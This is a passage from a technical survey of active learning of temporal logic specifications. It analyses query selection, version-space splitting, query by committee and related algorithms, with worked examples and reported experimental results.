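| Objects to place | Dinner plate, small plate, bowl, fork and knife | Dinner plate and bowl |
| Order | Dinner plate, then small plate, then bowl | Dinner plate, then bowl |
| Optional objects | None | Fork and knife |
| Forbidden object | None | Small plate |
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| Target was the most probable formula | 14 | 2 |
| Most probable formula differed by one clause | 4 | 2 |
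| Median similarity (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.73 to 0.94) | 0.78 (0.59 to 0.99) |

The median similarity over both tasks was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.94. The paper's introduction gives an average of 0.86, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.92. The figures may differ because one is a median and the other a mean.

Similarity is also hard to compare between the tasks. In the template, Task 1 has eight clauses and Task 2 has four, so one extra clause reduces a formula's similarity to 0.89 in Task 1 but to 0.80 in Task 2. Some of the near misses may not have been mistakes. In Task 1, a formula that omits "eventually the dinner plate" is equivalent to the target, because the ordering rules already require that plate, but it counts as one clause short.

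Still, the blind spot in the selection rule could explain the lower success rate in Task 2. If a participant placed the fork in both demonstrations, the robot had no direct way to ask whether a table without one was acceptable. With only six participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

After training, each robot set the table three times, and none of the 81 attempts produced an incorrect setting. This shows that the complete system works, but it is little evidence of the value of the queries. A robot that has learned an unnecessary ordering rule will still set the table correctly, because following the extra rule does not violate the target. Shah reports an estimated error rate of about 0.01% for an earlier robot that learned from 30 demonstrations and asked no questions. The study also had no comparison group that taught the robot with five demonstrations, so it cannot show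 how much the three queries helped.

### The size principle and the robot's own traces

The system applies clause counting to every labelled trace, whether the person or the robot produced it. The analysis below suggests that this is a mistake for the robot's traces.

*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) discusses two assumptions about where examples come from. Under strong sampling, someone draws the examples from the concept, as when a teacher demonstrates acceptable ways to set a table. The size principle follows from this assumption, because a stricter concept has fewer examples to draw from, so each is more probable. Under weak sampling, someone selects an item without regard to the concept and then labels it. Strict and loose hypotheses that agree with the label then explain it equally well.

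A robot's query fits the second description. The robot chooses the trace from its current belief, before the person answers, and would choose the same trace whichever formula was the target. In symbols,

P(trace, label | φ) = P(trace | earlier data) × P(label | trace, φ)

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the learner rescales its belief. With error-free labels, the second factor is either one or zero, so the number of clauses should have no effect.

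Suppose the learner knows that the robot must place the bowl but not whether the fork is forbidden or whether the plate must come first. The learner gives each of the four possible formulas a probability of 0.25 and asks about a table with only a bowl. This tests the plate rule but gives no information about the fork rule, because the robot did not place a fork.

| Fork forbidden? | Plate first? | Clauses | Before | After "yes", counting clauses | After "no", counting clauses |
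|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |

The probability that the fork is forbidden should stay at 0.50 after either answer, because the question doesn't test that rule. With clause counting, it rises to 0.67 after "yes" and falls to 0.46 after "no". The two answers are equally likely, so on average it rises to 0.56.

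The error grows with the number of clauses and answers. If one formula has three more clauses than another and both predict three "yes" answers correctly, clause counting multiplies the longer formula's odds against the shorter one by 512, when the correct multiplier is 1. This biases the learner towards the over-constrained formulas that the queries are meant to rule out. It also lowers the entropy of the belief without adding information.

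A later question can correct the error. In the example, the learner could ask about a table with a fork and a bowl, and the answer would settle whether the fork is forbidden. The error does more harm when the person answers only a few questions, as in the user study. Active still did better than Batch in the simulations, so the benefit of the queries outweighed the error there. A simple fix would be to count clauses only for demonstrations and use the alternative from the 2019 paper for the robot's own traces. That paper's evidence for clause counting came from demonstrations, so it does not justify using the method for queries.

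Strong sampling is only an approximation for demonstrations too, since people with fixed habits do not choose at random among all acceptable executions. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people did not consistently follow the size principle in their own reasoning, even when they knew explicitly that the examples came from the concept, although they followed it more often in that case.

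### Asking for a demonstration or a label

A robot that can learn from both demonstrations and labels can also choose which to request. A label provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide more because it is a whole trace. The person decides what the demonstration contains, so its expected information gain depends on how they choose.

In the example where the strict formula has probability 0.3 and the loose formula 0.7, asking about a table with only a bowl removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the strict formula is the target, a demonstration always has the plate first. The table below shows how much information a demonstration provides for three kinds of teacher, who differ in what they would demonstrate if the loose formula were the target. In each case, the learner is assumed to know which kind of teacher it has.

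| What the teacher does if the order does not matter | Gain from a demonstration, in bits |
|---|---|
| Always places the plate first, out of habit | 0 |
| Places the plate first in one demonstration out of three | 0.35 |
| Always leaves out the plate, to show that it is unnecessary | 0.88 |

Here a demonstration is as good as a label only if the teacher chooses an informative one. In other tasks, demonstrations are far better. Suppose the robot must place five objects in one particular order and all 120 orders are equally likely. One demonstration reveals the order and provides 6.9 bits. A question about one complete order has a 1 in 120 chance of a "yes" and provides only 0.07 bits. This favours starting with demonstrations, which show one complete way of doing the task, and then using labels to find out which features of the demonstrations were unnecessary.

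In the doctoral thesis *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) developed a robot that decides whether a demonstration or a label would be more useful. Shah examined how much the robot's learning depended on the measure of information it used and on whether the teacher chose demonstrations to be instructive. When the robot could choose the type of input, it converged to the target even if the teacher did not try to choose instructive demonstrations.

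In *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, Shah reports that people were better than a simulated teacher at training a robot through demonstrations alone, and that the best training protocol depended on the target formula. Simulations may exaggerate the advantage of labels over demonstrations because the simulated teacher chooses less instructive examples than a person would.

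## Splitting the version space with distinguishing traces

A learner can also choose its questions without giving each formula a probability. It keeps only the version space and tries to shrink it as quickly as possible. *Generalization as search* (Mitchell, 1982) treated learning in general as a search through candidate rules. Leaving out probabilities avoids the errors that clause counting introduced into the table-setting robot's belief, but the learner can no longer favour likely targets over unlikely ones.

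### Even and uneven splits

A yes-or-no label is guaranteed to remove half of the candidates only if the trace satisfies exactly half of them, and no trace can guarantee more. A learner that found such a trace every time would identify one of N inequivalent formulas in about log₂ N questions. Generalized binary search always asks about the trace that comes closest to an even split. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) counts each candidate as +1 if it predicts "yes" and −1 if it predicts "no", and the learner chooses the query whose total is nearest to zero. The absolute value of this total is the imbalance |2n − N| in Roy and Huang's "split" rule. The method is older than Nowak's paper, and *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) cites work on it from 1974.

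Binary search for a name in a sorted list can always halve the remaining entries because they are in order. Formulas have no such order, and Nowak points out that a halving query may not exist. Moderately uneven splits are not a serious problem. With 5.1 million candidates, perfect halving takes 22 questions, compared with 54 if every label removes a quarter of the remaining candidates and 147 if every label removes a tenth. The number of questions becomes unmanageable when each label removes only one or two candidates, however many remain.

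Angluin's binary strings, described earlier, are an artificial example, but ordinary specifications can cause the same problem. Suppose a robot can visit eight cells, and the eight candidates are "visit cell 1 and no other cell", "visit cell 2 and no other cell", and so on. A trace in which the robot visits only cell 3 satisfies only the third candidate. A trace in which it visits two cells, or none, satisfies no candidate, so its label is useless. Each useful trace therefore tests only one candidate, and a "no" removes only that one. The learner needs seven questions in the worst case, rather than three, and an average of 4.4 if the eight targets are equally common.

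The difficulty comes from the words "and no other cell". If the candidates were "visit cell 1", "visit cell 2" and so on, with other visits allowed, a trace through cells 1 to 4 would satisfy four of the eight. The learner could then halve the remaining four, then the remaining two, and finish in three questions.

Angluin proved a general version of this worst case. Take N different candidates, and suppose that every pair of them has the same set of acceptable traces in common. That set is empty in the example, but it would contain some traces if every candidate also allowed the robot to stay out of all eight cells. Suppose also that the teacher has not yet settled on a target, and answers "yes" to traces in the shared set and "no" to all others. Each answer removes at most one candidate and is truthful for all those that remain, so the learner may need N − 1 questions. Adding other formulas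 to the list does not help, because the teacher can still answer the same way.

### A learner that used equivalence queries

If the teacher can also answer equivalence queries, the worst case is much better. Angluin describes a strategy that needs at most log₂ N of them, provided the learner may propose any set of traces and not just one of the candidates. The learner proposes the set of traces that satisfy more than half of the remaining candidates. If this set is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample that rules out at least half of those candidates.

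In the eight-cell example, no trace satisfies more than half of the candidates, so the learner proposes that nothing is acceptable. The teacher has to reply with an acceptable trace, such as a visit to cell 5 alone, which identifies the target immediately. The improvement is possible because the teacher, who knows the target, finds an informative trace for the learner.

*Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) uses equivalence queries to learn LTLf formulas. The learner starts with no examples. It finds a formula of the smallest possible size that fits the examples so far, then checks with a teacher whether that formula is equivalent to the target. If not, the teacher returns a counterexample and the learner searches again. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that knew the target. It compared the two formulas and returned a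 trace that satisfied only one of them.

For six small targets, the learner needed between 5 and 11 counterexamples. For "p until q" it needed seven, so it asked eight equivalence queries, and the teacher answered "yes" to the last one. A person acting as the teacher would have had to check eight formulas and construct seven counterexamples. The number of examples grew roughly in line with the size of the target, although the paper's theoretical bound is exponential in that size. The bound assumes only that each example rules out at least one formula, but in practice an example usually rules out many.

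The teacher supplied every trace, so this learner never had to choose one. But Camacho and McIlraith remark that one can construct informative examples from traces on which two possible formulas disagree. A learner can find such traces without knowing the target formula, and then needs the person only to label them.

### Comparing two formulas at a time

To find the most even split, a program has to count how many candidates each available trace satisfies, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of candidates. Comparing only two formulas takes less. The learner picks its current hypothesis and one rival from the version space, and asks about a distinguishing trace, one that satisfies exactly one of the two. Whether the person accepts or rejects the trace, the label contradicts one of the two formulas, and the learner discards that formula along with every other candidate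 that conflicts with the label.

Each question is guaranteed to remove at least one candidate but may remove no more, so the rule may take N − 1 questions. We can apply it to the charging and delivering robot from the earlier sections, whose five candidates were A (deliver at some point), B (charge at some point), C (do both), D (charge, then deliver at the same step or later) and E (deliver, but not before the first charge). The learner starts with A as its hypothesis, considers smaller formulas first when choosing a rival, and uses the shortest distinguishing trace it can find.

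| Question | Hypothesis | Rival | Trace | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | c | B | A, C, D, E |
| 2 | A | C | d | A | C, D, E |
| 3 | C | D | d c | C | D, E |
| 4 | D | E | d c d | D | E |

Each row after the first assumes that the person answered "no" to the previous question. If the five targets are equally likely, the learner needs 2.8 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the best plan, which begins with "d c". The learner does not begin with "d c" because that trace does not distinguish A from B or C. It does distinguish A from D and E, but so does the shorter trace "d", which the learner finds first.

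### Roy and Huang's algorithm

Roy and Huang built a complete learner for LTLf around this comparison. The learner divides the formulas into classes that grow in size, where the size of a formula is its number of operators and propositions. G(a → F b), for example, has size 5. A negated proposition counts as one. The learner works as follows:

1. It obtains labels for a few initial traces.
2. It lists the formulas in the smallest class that agree with those labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. If there are none, it moves to the next class.
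3. It puts the other candidates, the rivals, in order and compares the hypothesis with them one at a time.
4. If no trace distinguishes a rival from the hypothesis, the two are equivalent. The learner discards the rival without asking the person anything.
5. If a distinguishing trace exists, the learner asks about it and removes every candidate that conflicts with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place. The learner then starts a new round of comparisons.
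6. When a round ends without a question, the learner adds the formulas from the next class that agree with all the labels so far. It stops after the largest class.

A task in which a robot picks up and delivers objects illustrates step 5. At one point, the learner's hypothesis was G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires every pickup to be followed by a delivery at some later step. The rival formula was the target, which also forbids a second pickup before that delivery. The learner asked about a trace with two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The simulated teacher rejected it, so the rival became the hypothesis. Starting with two labelled traces and no hints about the formula, the learner needed 20 labels in total to finish this task.

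Step 4 matters because a list of formulas contains many ways of writing the same requirement. For example, F d is equivalent to d ∨ F d, to d U F d and to (F d) U d. The program filters out some simple repetitions, such as F F d, but it would keep these three.

Roy and Huang prove that the learner identifies the target if four conditions hold:

- The target, or a formula equivalent to it, is in the largest class that the learner searches.
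- Every label is correct.
- The learner finds a distinguishing trace whenever two formulas are not equivalent.
- The learner does not stop while any distinguishable rival remains.

If the largest class contains N inequivalent formulas, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial traces, because each label removes at least one formula together with all its equivalents, and correct labels never remove the target. When the learner stops, all the remaining formulas, including the target, are equivalent to its hypothesis.

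The same argument works if formulas count as equivalent when they agree on every trace possible in a given environment. N may then be smaller, and the learner finds a formula that agrees with the target on all of those traces.

The condition on the largest class matters because, if the target is too complex for every class, a simpler formula may still agree with all the labels, and the learner would return it without any sign of a problem. The theorem holds for any order of the rivals because its guarantee comes from checking all of them, though a better order can reduce the number of questions.

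### Which rival to compare first

Roy and Huang report results for four orders.

| Order | Rivals that come first |
|---|---|
| Smallest first | The smallest formulas |
| Closest | Those that agree with the hypothesis on the most sample traces |
| Farthest | Those that disagree with the hypothesis on the most sample traces |
| Split | Those whose distinguishing trace divides the version space most evenly |

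For the closest and farthest orders, the program drew 200 random traces at the start of each run and measured the fraction on which two formulas disagreed. For the split order, it searched a pool of short traces, for each rival, for the first one that distinguished the rival from the hypothesis, then counted how many candidates the trace satisfied. Rivals with no distinguishing trace in the pool came last.

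They combined each order with two stopping rules. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner continues until no distinguishable rival is left, as the theorem requires. Under the top-3 rule, it compares the hypothesis with only the first three rivals in each round. If none of the three leads to a question, it stops searching the current class.

The experiments used 36 targets based on common specification patterns. For 20 of them, any combination of three propositions could hold at each step, so the learner could query any trace. The other 16 came from four simulated environments, and the learner could query only traces possible in the target's environment. The environments were an office where an agent collects coffee and mail, a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger, and two small grids where an agent needs a key to open a door. A program with access to the target labelled every trace,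 including ten random ones at the start. Each combination of order and stopping rule was run five times per target with different random seeds, giving 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 80 in the environments.

The learner identified the target in all 180 runs under the exhaustive rule, whatever the order. The table gives the mean number of labelled traces, including the initial ones, under that rule and the number of successful runs under the top-3 rule.

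| Order | Free traces: labels, exhaustive | Free traces: top-3 successes out of 100 | Environments: labels, exhaustive | Environments: top-3 successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 16.2 | 92 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Closest | 15.9 | 64 | 12.2 | 40 |
| Farthest | 16.1 | 100 | 12.5 | 41 |
| Split | 15.7 | 100 | 12.4 | 64 |

The theorem predicts the perfect success rate under the exhaustive rule, since every target was in the searched class and every label was correct. The order made little difference to the number of questions, which is a more informative result. On free traces, the best and worst orders differed by half a question, or 3%. Target size mattered far more. With the smallest-first order, the mean rose from 10.6 labels for targets of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7.

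Those 20.9 labels are also far below the theoretical maximum. For size-7 targets, the program generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Many of these were equivalent, so N was smaller, but the learner clearly removed large groups of candidates with each label. Specifications like those in the eight-cell example, which cannot be removed in large groups, do not seem to have dominated these version spaces.

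### Why the closest rivals are a poor choice

Under the top-3 rule the order matters a great deal, and comparing the closest rivals first gave the worst results on free traces. Equivalent formulas agree on every trace, so their distance from the hypothesis is always zero and they come first. If the hypothesis is F d, the three equivalents d ∨ F d, d U F d and (F d) U d can fill all three places. The learner then discards them and stops because it has nothing to ask about, even if a different formula such as F(c ∧ F d) still agrees with every label. Roy and Huang found that every failed run stopped this way, with distinguishable candidates remaining.

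The closest order also appeared to need few labels under the top-3 rule, averaging 13.5 on free traces. But this average includes the 36 runs that stopped without finding the target.

Environments create many more equivalent rivals. In the office, the agent never starts on a marked cell, so a formula that requires coffee at the first step is always false there. Adding "or there is coffee at the first step" to any hypothesis gives a rival that no possible trace can distinguish from it, and the same is true for every other marked place. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run in environments, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. With the smallest-first order and the top-3 rule, only 5 of the 35 office runs succeeded.

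The farthest order avoided the problem on free traces but hardly helped in environments, probably because random behaviour there seldom reveals the remaining differences between formulas. If two formulas disagree on only one in a thousand random traces, a sample of 200 will usually include none of those traces, so the formulas appear to be at distance zero, like equivalent ones.

The split order did better because its pool contains every possible trace up to a certain length rather than a random sample. Any rival that differs from the hypothesis on one of these traces comes before all the rivals that do not. A learner with this order can therefore stop too early only if all remaining differences require longer traces. This is more common in environments, where an agent may have to walk some distance before it reaches anything the formula mentions.

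The top-3 rule saved at most 2.5 questions on average on free traces and between 1.8 and 3.8 in environments, but the learner returned the wrong formula in up to half of the environment runs. The exhaustive rule is clearly better when a program has time to check all the rivals, and the order then matters little. If the program has to stop early, the split order is the best of the four.

### What the comparison leaves open

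None of the four orders is generalized binary search, so the small effect of order does not mean that even splits have little value. The distinguishing traces include every trace that divides the version space, because any such trace has the hypothesis on one side and some rival on the other. But the split order considers only the first distinguishing trace it finds for each rival. With hypothesis A in the five-formula example, that trace is always "c" or "d", so the learner never considers "d c", the most even split. The experiments did not include a learner that searched all the traces, so they do not show whether one would need noticeably fewer questions.

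The split order also counts equivalent formulas separately. Nowak assumes that all the hypotheses are different, but Roy and Huang's version space contains equivalent formulas until the learner happens to compare them with its hypothesis. Suppose the list holds A to E and three other ways of writing A, eight formulas in all. The trace "d" satisfies four of the eight, so it seems to split the list better than "d c", which satisfies six. But "d" separates only one meaning from the other four, while "d c" divides the five meanings three to two. In a real list, every formula has equivalents, but some have many more than others, so the counts can mislead there too.

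Counting the ten initial traces makes the orders look more alike than they are. The learner did not choose these traces, which were drawn at random for every order. If each had halved the version space, they would have reduced 5.1 million formulas to about 5,000 before the first chosen question. For free targets of size 2, the learner chose fewer than one trace per run on average with the smallest-first order, so a better order could hardly reduce that number. Over all the free targets, it chose an average of 5.7 traces with the split order and 6.2 with the smallest-first order, a difference of 8%, compared with 3% when the initial traces are included. Subtracting ten traces per run does not work for the environments, where some runs used as few as five labelled traces in total, presumably because several of the random ones were identical.

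The learner also had information about the target's size that it would not normally have. In each run, the largest class contained formulas one size larger than the target, so this limit gave the target's size almost exactly. A looser limit would mean generating more formulas and separating more candidates.

Finally, the experiments used a simulated teacher instead of people. It always labeled traces correctly, however long or confusing they were. A person might find some distinguishing traces hard to judge, particularly when two formulas differ only in an unusual case the person has never considered. A single wrong label could also permanently remove the target from the version space. Roy and Huang leave human users and incorrect labels to future work.

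## Query by committee with a sample of formulas

Uncertainty sampling and generalized binary search both require summing over all the candidate formulas, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of them. In query by committee, the learner instead draws a small sample of candidates, called the committee, and asks about the trace on which their predictions disagree most.

### The original method

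*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) developed the method for models with continuous weights. The version space of such a model is a region in the space of possible weights, and the best question cuts its volume in half. The region's shape is usually too complicated to calculate the volumes, and ordinary training finds only one point in it. The algorithm therefore draws 2k random points from the region to get a rough picture of it, finds an input that k of them classify as positive and k as negative, and asks for its label. As k grows, the questions come closer to halving the volume exactly.

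One of their examples is high–low, a game in which a learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1. Suppose the answers so far place the number between 0.4 and 0.8. A random guess has a 60% chance of falling outside this interval, where the learner already knows the answer. Two committee members drawn from the interval, such as 0.5 and 0.7, disagree only about guesses between them, so asking about one of those guesses always rules out part of the interval. As the interval shrinks, random guesses provide less information, while the committee's questions remain equally useful.

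In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a version with two members. The learner receives a stream of random unlabelled examples. For each one, it draws two candidates from its current belief and asks for the label only if they disagree. If a candidate drawn this way accepts the example with probability p, the two disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the label is certain. The method therefore favours even splits without calculating p. The learner stops after a long run of examples without disagreement.

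### What the guarantees assume

Freund and colleagues proved that this learner can reach a prediction error of ε with a number of labels that grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). The proof has several conditions:

- The target comes from a probability distribution that the learner knows.
- Every label is correct.
- The examples arrive at random, and the prediction error refers to examples from the same source.
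- The candidates have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of labels they can produce.
- The expected information gain of the learner's questions never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Any finite list of formulas has a finite VC dimension, but the last condition is harder to meet. Freund and colleagues proved that it holds for certain geometric problems, in which the version space is a bounded convex region and each example cuts it with a plane. For one such problem, they showed that a question provides at least 0.672 bits on average, whatever the region's dimension.

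Temporal logic formulas have no such geometry. In the earlier problem with eight cells, where each candidate allows the robot to visit exactly one, every useful trace separates one candidate from the other seven, so a committee cannot find a trace that splits the candidates more evenly. If all eight are equally likely, the first question provides 0.54 bits. With 1,000 cells, it would provide only 0.011.

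Because the traces come from a random stream, the learner may also have to examine many of them before two members disagree. Seung and colleagues noted that their search for a question took longer as the learner became more accurate. Low prediction error on random traces is also a weak standard for a specification. A learned formula that differs from the target on one random trace in a thousand counts as 99.9% accurate, even if the robot enters a forbidden room in that trace.

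### Vote entropy and sampling error

A common measure of disagreement is vote entropy. If v of the k committee members accept a trace, the vote share is s = v/k and the vote entropy is h(s). This is the formula for the expected information gain of an error-free label, h(p), with the vote share s in place of the acceptance probability p.

If the k members are independent draws from the belief, the vote share equals p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). Two members give a very crude estimate, because whenever they disagree, the vote share is one half and the vote entropy is 1 bit, whether the belief is split 50–50 or 80–20. With ten members, the two splits begin to be distinguishable, since an 80–20 split produces about two votes on the smaller side, give or take 1.3, while an even split produces about five, give or take 1.6.

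In the example of the charging and delivering robot, suppose the learner again has the uneven belief that favours D and E. The two best questions are then "d c d" (p = 0.50, a gain of 1 bit) and "d c" (p = 0.20, a gain of 0.72 bits). The table shows how often a random committee would rank each one higher. The same formula can appear in a committee more than once.

| Members | Standard error at p = 0.50 | "d c d" ranks higher | "d c" ranks higher | Tie |
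|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 94% | 3% | 3% |

Choosing "d c" by mistake would cost 0.28 bits. Mistakes between traces with more similar acceptance probabilities are more common but cost less.

Sampling error matters more when the learner compares many traces, because some will produce an even vote by luck. A trace with p = 0.20 has a 2.6% chance of splitting a ten-member committee five to five, so about 26 of 1,000 such traces would do so. A learner can reduce this problem by shortlisting traces with a small committee, then scoring the shortlist again with newly drawn members.

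### Three ways to form a committee

The calculations above require independent samples from the belief. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the method that the table-setting robot uses, produces correlated samples because each formula is either the same as the previous one or a modification of it. Suppose the predictions of successive samples have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically with the number of steps between samples. Nineteen samples then provide about as much information about p as one independent sample, so 10,000 provide about as much as 530 independent samples. Twenty consecutive samples would make a very poor committee, but twenty taken 50 steps apart would be almost independent. Any error in the belief, such as the excess probability that clause counting gives to long formulas, also affects the committee.

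A simpler method is to form the committee from the smallest formulas that agree with the labels. This requires no probabilities, but it leaves out complex formulas even when they are likely. E is the largest of the robot's five candidates, and a committee of the other four would accept "d c d" unanimously. The learner would therefore rate the question as useless, although it is the only one that separates D from E. Like Roy and Huang's top-3 rule, the committee would miss a real difference because it includes too few candidates.

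Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, tested a similar shortcut on 166 tasks. Their learner looked for a program instead of a formula, and each question showed the user an input and asked for the correct output. The learner needed an average of 4.07 questions when it used the smallest programs, 3.84 when it sampled programs from its belief, and 4.94 when it chose at random among questions that would distinguish at least two programs. The shortcut added only 0.23 questions on average compared with sampling, perhaps because the belief also gave small programs higher probabilities.

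A learner can also use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The learner uses the solver to find a formula that fits the labelled traces, adds a constraint that rules out that formula, and repeats the search. The order in which the solver finds formulas depends on its search procedure and on any preferences the designer adds, so the formulas are not a random sample. Their vote share therefore does not estimate p, and the standard error formula does not apply.

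### Formulas with the same meaning

Solvers and size-ordered lists often return several versions of one formula. If each version gets its own vote, the votes can mislead the learner just as the counts did in Roy and Huang's split order, where extra ways of writing A made "d" look like a more even split than "d c".

To group equivalent formulas, the learner can first evaluate every committee member on a fixed set of traces. Formulas with different results cannot be equivalent. For each pair with the same results, the learner searches for a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas, and merges the pair if it proves that none exists. A committee of 20 has at most 190 pairs to check, so this takes far fewer checks than grouping millions of candidates.

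If the committee is a list, each group of equivalent formulas should have one vote. If the members are samples from the belief, the learner should keep the repeated votes, because a formula with probability 0.50 ought to appear in about half the samples. In that case, the learner should correct for multiple spellings in the belief itself. Otherwise, a meaning will receive extra probability just because the language has many ways to write it.

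### Candidates from one demonstration and a sentence

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, an early system that queries people about solver-generated LTL formulas. A user types a command for a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up objects. If the system cannot interpret the command, the user demonstrates it once. The system then proposes several formulas and shows the user new behaviours to find out which formula is right.

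One demonstration rules out very little, so the system makes two assumptions to generate unacceptable traces. The first is that the user would have stopped earlier if a shorter behaviour had been enough, which makes every incomplete beginning of the demonstration unacceptable. The second is that a user who picks up two items would not have been satisfied with one. If the charging and delivering robot's demonstration were "c d", the first assumption would make "c" unacceptable and rule out B, "the robot charges at some point", before the system asks anything. That would be a mistake if the user only wanted the robot to charge.

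The solver represents a formula as a graph with a limited number of nodes, each containing an operator or a proposition. Its variables record which symbol each node contains, how the nodes are connected, and whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace. The constraints require the formula to be true of the demonstration and false of the unacceptable traces. The solver also favors small formulas and formulas whose symbols match words in the user's command. Gavran (2022), in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, explains that setting a maximum size instead of an exact one lets the solver balance size against word matches.

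In the main experiment, the solver produced five candidates of up to four nodes. To choose a question, LtlTalk takes the two highest-ranked candidates and finds a trace that satisfies exactly one of them. It also chooses the objects and terrain on the grid, and keeps the trace short and the grid simple so that the user can judge the behaviour easily. The other three candidates don't affect the choice, but the system removes any that conflict with the answer. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so five candidates take at most four questions.

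For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", the candidates included picking up one item of any colour, picking up every red item, and crossing a wet tile first. LtlTalk showed the robot taking a green item, which the user rejected. It then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepted this, and only the correct formula remained.

Gavran and colleagues tested ten tasks with known targets and ran each one five times because the solver did not always return the same formulas. The system asked 2.4 questions on average.

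| Version of the system | Runs that found the target, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked candidate, without questions | 15 |
| Complete system | 38 |
| No use of the words in the command | 9 |
| No assumption that the user would have stopped earlier | 16 |

The questions more than doubled the success rate, but they worked only because the command and the demonstration had already produced a good set of candidates. Gavran and colleagues report no tests with human participants, so the results do not show how often people would misjudge the behaviours.

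LtlTalk's main weakness is that it generates candidates only once. It found the target in all 38 runs where the target was among the initial five candidates, and failed in the 12 where it was not. Gavran and colleagues call such omissions rare in practice, which seems optimistic given these results, although ten of the failures involved two targets too large for the four-node limit. Raising the limit to five nodes recovered one of these targets. The other command asked for one item from each of two places, in any order, but the system learned to collect them in the order of the demonstration because that formula was shorter.

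The system cannot tell from the user's answers that the target formula is missing from the candidates. Each trace satisfies exactly one of the two formulas being compared, so one of them always agrees with the answer and the set of candidates never becomes empty. The system could search for new candidates after each answer, using the labelled traces as further examples, but the user would have to wait longer. The average total wait was 9.6 seconds, most of it spent generating the initial candidates.

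### How many samples are enough

Ji and colleagues' algorithm, SampleSy, keeps drawing programs that agree with all the answers so far, rather than relying on a fixed candidate set. It does much of this sampling while the user is thinking. It then uses a solver to find the question whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest samples. For a yes-or-no label, this is the question that splits the samples most evenly.

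They also prove a bound on the sampling error. Let the cost of a question be the share of the belief that remains after the less helpful answer. This is 0.50 for an even split and 0.80 for an 80–20 split. If the learner has M traces to choose from and draws n independent samples, the bound for yes-or-no labels is

P(chosen cost > (1 + t) × lowest possible cost) ≤ 4M · exp(−nt²/8)

where t is the excess that the learner is willing to tolerate. With 1,000 traces, including one that splits the belief evenly, about 9,000 samples guarantee a cost of at most 0.55 with 95% probability. A million traces would require about 14,600 samples, because the number grows only with the logarithm of M.

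Far fewer samples were enough in practice. Lowering the limit from 5,000 samples to 20 increased the number of questions by 3.6% on program-repair tasks and 0.5% on text-manipulation tasks. With only two samples, the hardest 30% of tasks took 50% more questions for program repair and 12.7% more for text manipulation.

The bound also applies to temporal logic formulas, because it depends only on the candidates' predictions, but it requires independent samples, which Markov chain Monte Carlo does not provide. Ji and colleagues obtain them by grouping program fragments by their outputs on the inputs already asked about, then sampling from the groups that lead to the right answers. A learner could group parts of an LTLf formula in the same way, by whether they are true at each step of the labelled traces. However, ten traces of six steps each allow up to 2⁶⁰ groups, although small formulas would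 produce far fewer.

The numbers of questions needed to learn programs do not apply to learning temporal logic formulas. A program's output can be any of many numbers or strings, so one answer may eliminate nearly all the candidates, while a yes-or-no label on a trace provides at most one bit of information.

Even a large committee can also agree on every trace while a rival formula is still possible. A rival with a probability of 0.01 has an 82% chance of being absent from 20 samples. SampleSy therefore uses a solver to check separately whether any two remaining programs can be distinguished.

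A second algorithm, EpsSy, asks fewer questions but has a small risk of error. It keeps one recommended program and, where possible, asks questions that would have about an even chance of exposing the program if it were wrong. In the experiments, it stopped once the recommendation was consistent with the answers to five such questions, or earlier if nearly all the samples were equivalent. It averaged 3.25 questions, compared with 3.84 for SampleSy, and returned a wrong program in 0.6% of runs.

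That low error rate was measured in experiments and does not follow from the theorem. The theorem would require 17 survived questions and about 14,000 samples to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in a session of up to 20 questions. The simulated users also never made mistakes, whereas one wrong answer from a real person could make EpsSy discard a correct recommendation.

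## Finding a trace to ask about, and what the computation costs

The person waits before each question while the learner chooses a trace. The learner stores the candidate formulas, finds traces that could distinguish them, and scores those traces by one of the rules described so far. Each task has its own time and memory requirements. For example, a program can hold millions of formulas in memory but have no practical way to find the best trace for them.

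### Storing the candidates

The most direct method is to list every formula up to some size. Roy and Huang's program starts with the propositions and their negations, then builds larger formulas by joining smaller ones with an operator. Only formulas that agree with the labels enter the version space, but the program keeps the others because they may be parts of larger formulas that do agree. For instance, if the person accepts "c d", G d is ruled out, but F G d still fits because it requires only that the trace end with a delivery.

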